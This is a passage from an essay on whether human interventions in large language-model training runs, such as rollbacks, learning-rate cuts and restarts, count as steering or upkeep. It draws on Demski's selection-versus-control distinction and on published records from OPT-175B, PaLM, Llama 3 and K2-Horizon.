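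The K2 Team's loss monitor falls between these cases. It reacts to the loss, but always in the same way. It works much like a thermostat, one of the examples in Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* (2019). A thermostat corrects the temperature without trying out possible responses, so Hubinger and colleagues' definition excludes it. Demski thinks such systems are still worth studying as a kind of optimization.

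Demski distinguishes selection, which tries many options and keeps the best, from control, which has to act well along a single path, as a guided missile does. He classes gradient descent as selection because bad weights along the way do no harm if the final ones are good. He adds that selection can contain control, since each choice of what to try next uses computing time.

A large training run has a strong element of control in this sense, because the team has the budget for only one full path and each step determines where the next one starts. Checkpoints allow some selection, because the team can return to an earlier point and try again. When one branch of the K2-Horizon run kept spiking near step 199,540 and another didn't, the team could compare the actual outcomes and choose a branch.

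The distinction between selection and control also explains why it is so hard to say how much higher the loss would have been without engineers. In selection, we can compare the chosen option with the rejected ones, but in control, as Demski points out, we have to imagine the paths not taken. It is unclear what the baseline would be, since a run without engineers might have stopped at the first fault, kept training after a divergence, or never started.

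Researchers haven't settled on one definition of optimization. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger called it "notoriously difficult to define" and mentioned Flint's essay as one of several alternatives to his own approach. The research agenda *Defining optimization* lists the lack of an accepted formal definition as one of its core problems. The definitions treat a loss monitor differently, so we can't use them to determine how much of the optimization in a run is human.

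### Repair and steering

Intuitively, repairing a run differs from steering it. Replacing a GPU lets the update rule continue as before, while lowering the learning rate changes the rule and therefore every later step. A rollback is somewhere in between, because the update rule produced the checkpoint and will produce the steps that follow, but a person or an automated system chose where to resume.

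One objection is that people also chose the original settings. Halving the learning rate at step 61,000 produces exactly the same updates whether an engineer planned the cut before the run or decided on it during it. In OPT-175B's run, people, not Adam, chose both the planned decline from the peak learning rate and the manual cuts that replaced it. If the manual cuts count as human steering, the plan should too, which would mean that every run involves human steering.

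A planned learning-rate schedule draws on earlier runs, while a mid-run cut also responds to what has happened in the current one. The OPT team couldn't have scheduled its manual cuts in advance, because it didn't know when the loss would diverge.

Feedback can also be automated. Before the run starts, a team could write a rule to go back 1,000 steps and lower the learning rate by a third if the loss diverges. That rule could then be treated as part of a longer update rule. *A Generalizable Approach to Learning Optimizers* (2021) describes a step in that direction. The researchers trained a neural network to adjust the settings of other training runs and let it restart them from checkpoints. They argued that a learned optimizer should ideally handle all the tuning a person would do, including restarts after a divergence.

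The network used restarts effectively when training diverged, especially if the initial settings were very unstable. It didn't learn anything as sophisticated as population-based training, which trains many copies of a model and replaces poor ones with altered versions of better ones. When a system handles its own restarts, the optimizer does what engineers once did by hand. Whether a restart counts as part of the update rule or as supervision of the run therefore depends partly on where programmers put the code.

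The remaining distinctively human contribution is judgement that nobody has turned into a rule. *Interactive Training* (2025), which presents software for changing settings during training, warns that different experts or AI agents might make different changes to the same run and get different models. If so, the final model depends on the operators' choices as well as on the data and the original settings. The paper lists this as a limitation of its software but doesn't measure how much the results differ. Giving copies of one run to several teams would measure the difference, but at a large scale this would multiply the cost.

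The software also records all interventions so that others can replay them. Nobody has to watch the loss during a replay, but it still repeats every decision the original operator made.

### Upkeep and judgement

Another defence of the update rule is that every optimizing system needs upkeep. A growing tree needs soil, air and water, but we still say that the tree grows. Flint discusses a person trying to earn money, who couldn't do so without a liver, but it makes no sense to ask what share of the earning the liver does. Flint says the same about a car's fuel pump, which is necessary for driving but isn't the "engine of locomotion".

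In biology, the helper can also be a separate organism. *Scaffolded Reproducers, Scaffolded Agents* discusses viruses and genes, which can reproduce only with machinery that isn't their own. A virus needs a cell to copy it, but the virus's genes determine what the cell makes. Similarly, in an ordinary restart, the cluster and its recovery software keep the calculation going, while the update rule and the data determine its result.

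The comparison to a liver maintaining the body fits a rollback less well. An operator uses the loss to decide which stretch of training to keep, whereas a liver doesn't work differently when the person's bank balance falls. The operator is therefore selecting on the same quantity the update rule is designed to lower. Calling a rollback upkeep would hide the fact that operators discard branches because of their results.

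This suggests classifying an intervention by whether it depends on how well the model is learning. Replacing a dead GPU doesn't, so it is upkeep. Rolling back after a loss spike or lowering the learning rate because the loss has diverged does, so it counts as direction. The K2 Team's monitor meets this test just as an engineer would, because people can do upkeep by hand and software can select among training paths.

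Whether an intervention depends on the loss doesn't always show whether it is maintenance or steers training. A hardware fault may cause a loss spike, and an engineer who responds by rolling back the run and replacing the GPU is repairing a machine. Moving a run to a larger cluster doesn't depend on the loss, but it can lead to a new batch size and learning rate, as it did for Marin. In such cases it helps to classify each part of the intervention separately. Replacing the GPU or moving the job is maintenance, while choosing a checkpoint or a new learning rate steers training.

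Flint would probably object even to separating the update rule from its upkeep, because he argues that we can't generally expect to find one part of a system that does the optimizing. The separation still seems reasonable for Llama 3's restarts, because the software that handled them hardly affected how the weights changed. It is much less reasonable for OPT-175B, where engineers responded to the loss, changed the learning rate and chose where to resume, and all three affected the next steps.

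### Limits of the evidence

The published records can't show how often supervision works, because developers rarely publish runs that fail. BigScience did publish its failed 104-billion-parameter trials for BLOOM, but it had a later success to report alongside them. If engineers rescued half of all troubled runs and developers published only those, the success rate in the published records would be 100% instead of 50%. The records may also omit runs that never got into trouble, if their developers saw nothing worth describing.

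Developers also differ in what they count as a rollback. PaLM's engineers returned to checkpoints about 100 steps before each spike, roughly 20 times in all. The K2 Team counts a resumption as a rollback only if it goes back more than 250 steps, and classes shorter ones as restarts. By that definition, PaLM would have had no rollbacks if its engineers stopped the run within 150 steps after each spike. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* uses "rollbacks" for progress lost when a job returns to a saved checkpoint, and includes loss spikes among the reasons to restart a job. A single count of rollbacks in this sense can mix hardware repair with selection on the loss.

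Even a figure for manual work may not show how much people steered a run. Meta's count of three interruptions that needed significant manual work on Llama 3 covers only keeping the job running. It leaves out decisions about the data mixture, which required little repair work but affected what the model learned. The 35 manual restarts of OPT-175B took a lot of work but did little to steer the run.

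The most serious gap is that no large run in the public record has a matching run with the same starting weights, data and hardware but no human intervention after the start. Restarts hardly need this comparison, since a stopped job makes no progress. For rollbacks and learning-rate cuts, only a matching run or a shorter branch without the intervention could show what would have happened otherwise. The K2-Horizon models with 7 and 32 billion weights were trained on the same batches, but their sizes and learning rates differed, and a team monitored both. Marin's branches from step 80,000 are closer to a controlled comparison, although even the branch with the old architecture had a rebuilt optimizer state.

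A partial test would use less compute than a full twin. When engineers roll back a run, they could let the abandoned branch train for another 5,000 steps to see whether it recovers. Doing this for all 40 K2-Horizon rollbacks would have added 200,000 steps, or 44% of the run. Testing five chosen at random would have added less than 6%. If none of the five recovered, the team could be fairly confident that most of the rollbacks were necessary, because if half of all the abandoned branches would recover, the chance of seeing five failures in a row would be only 3%.
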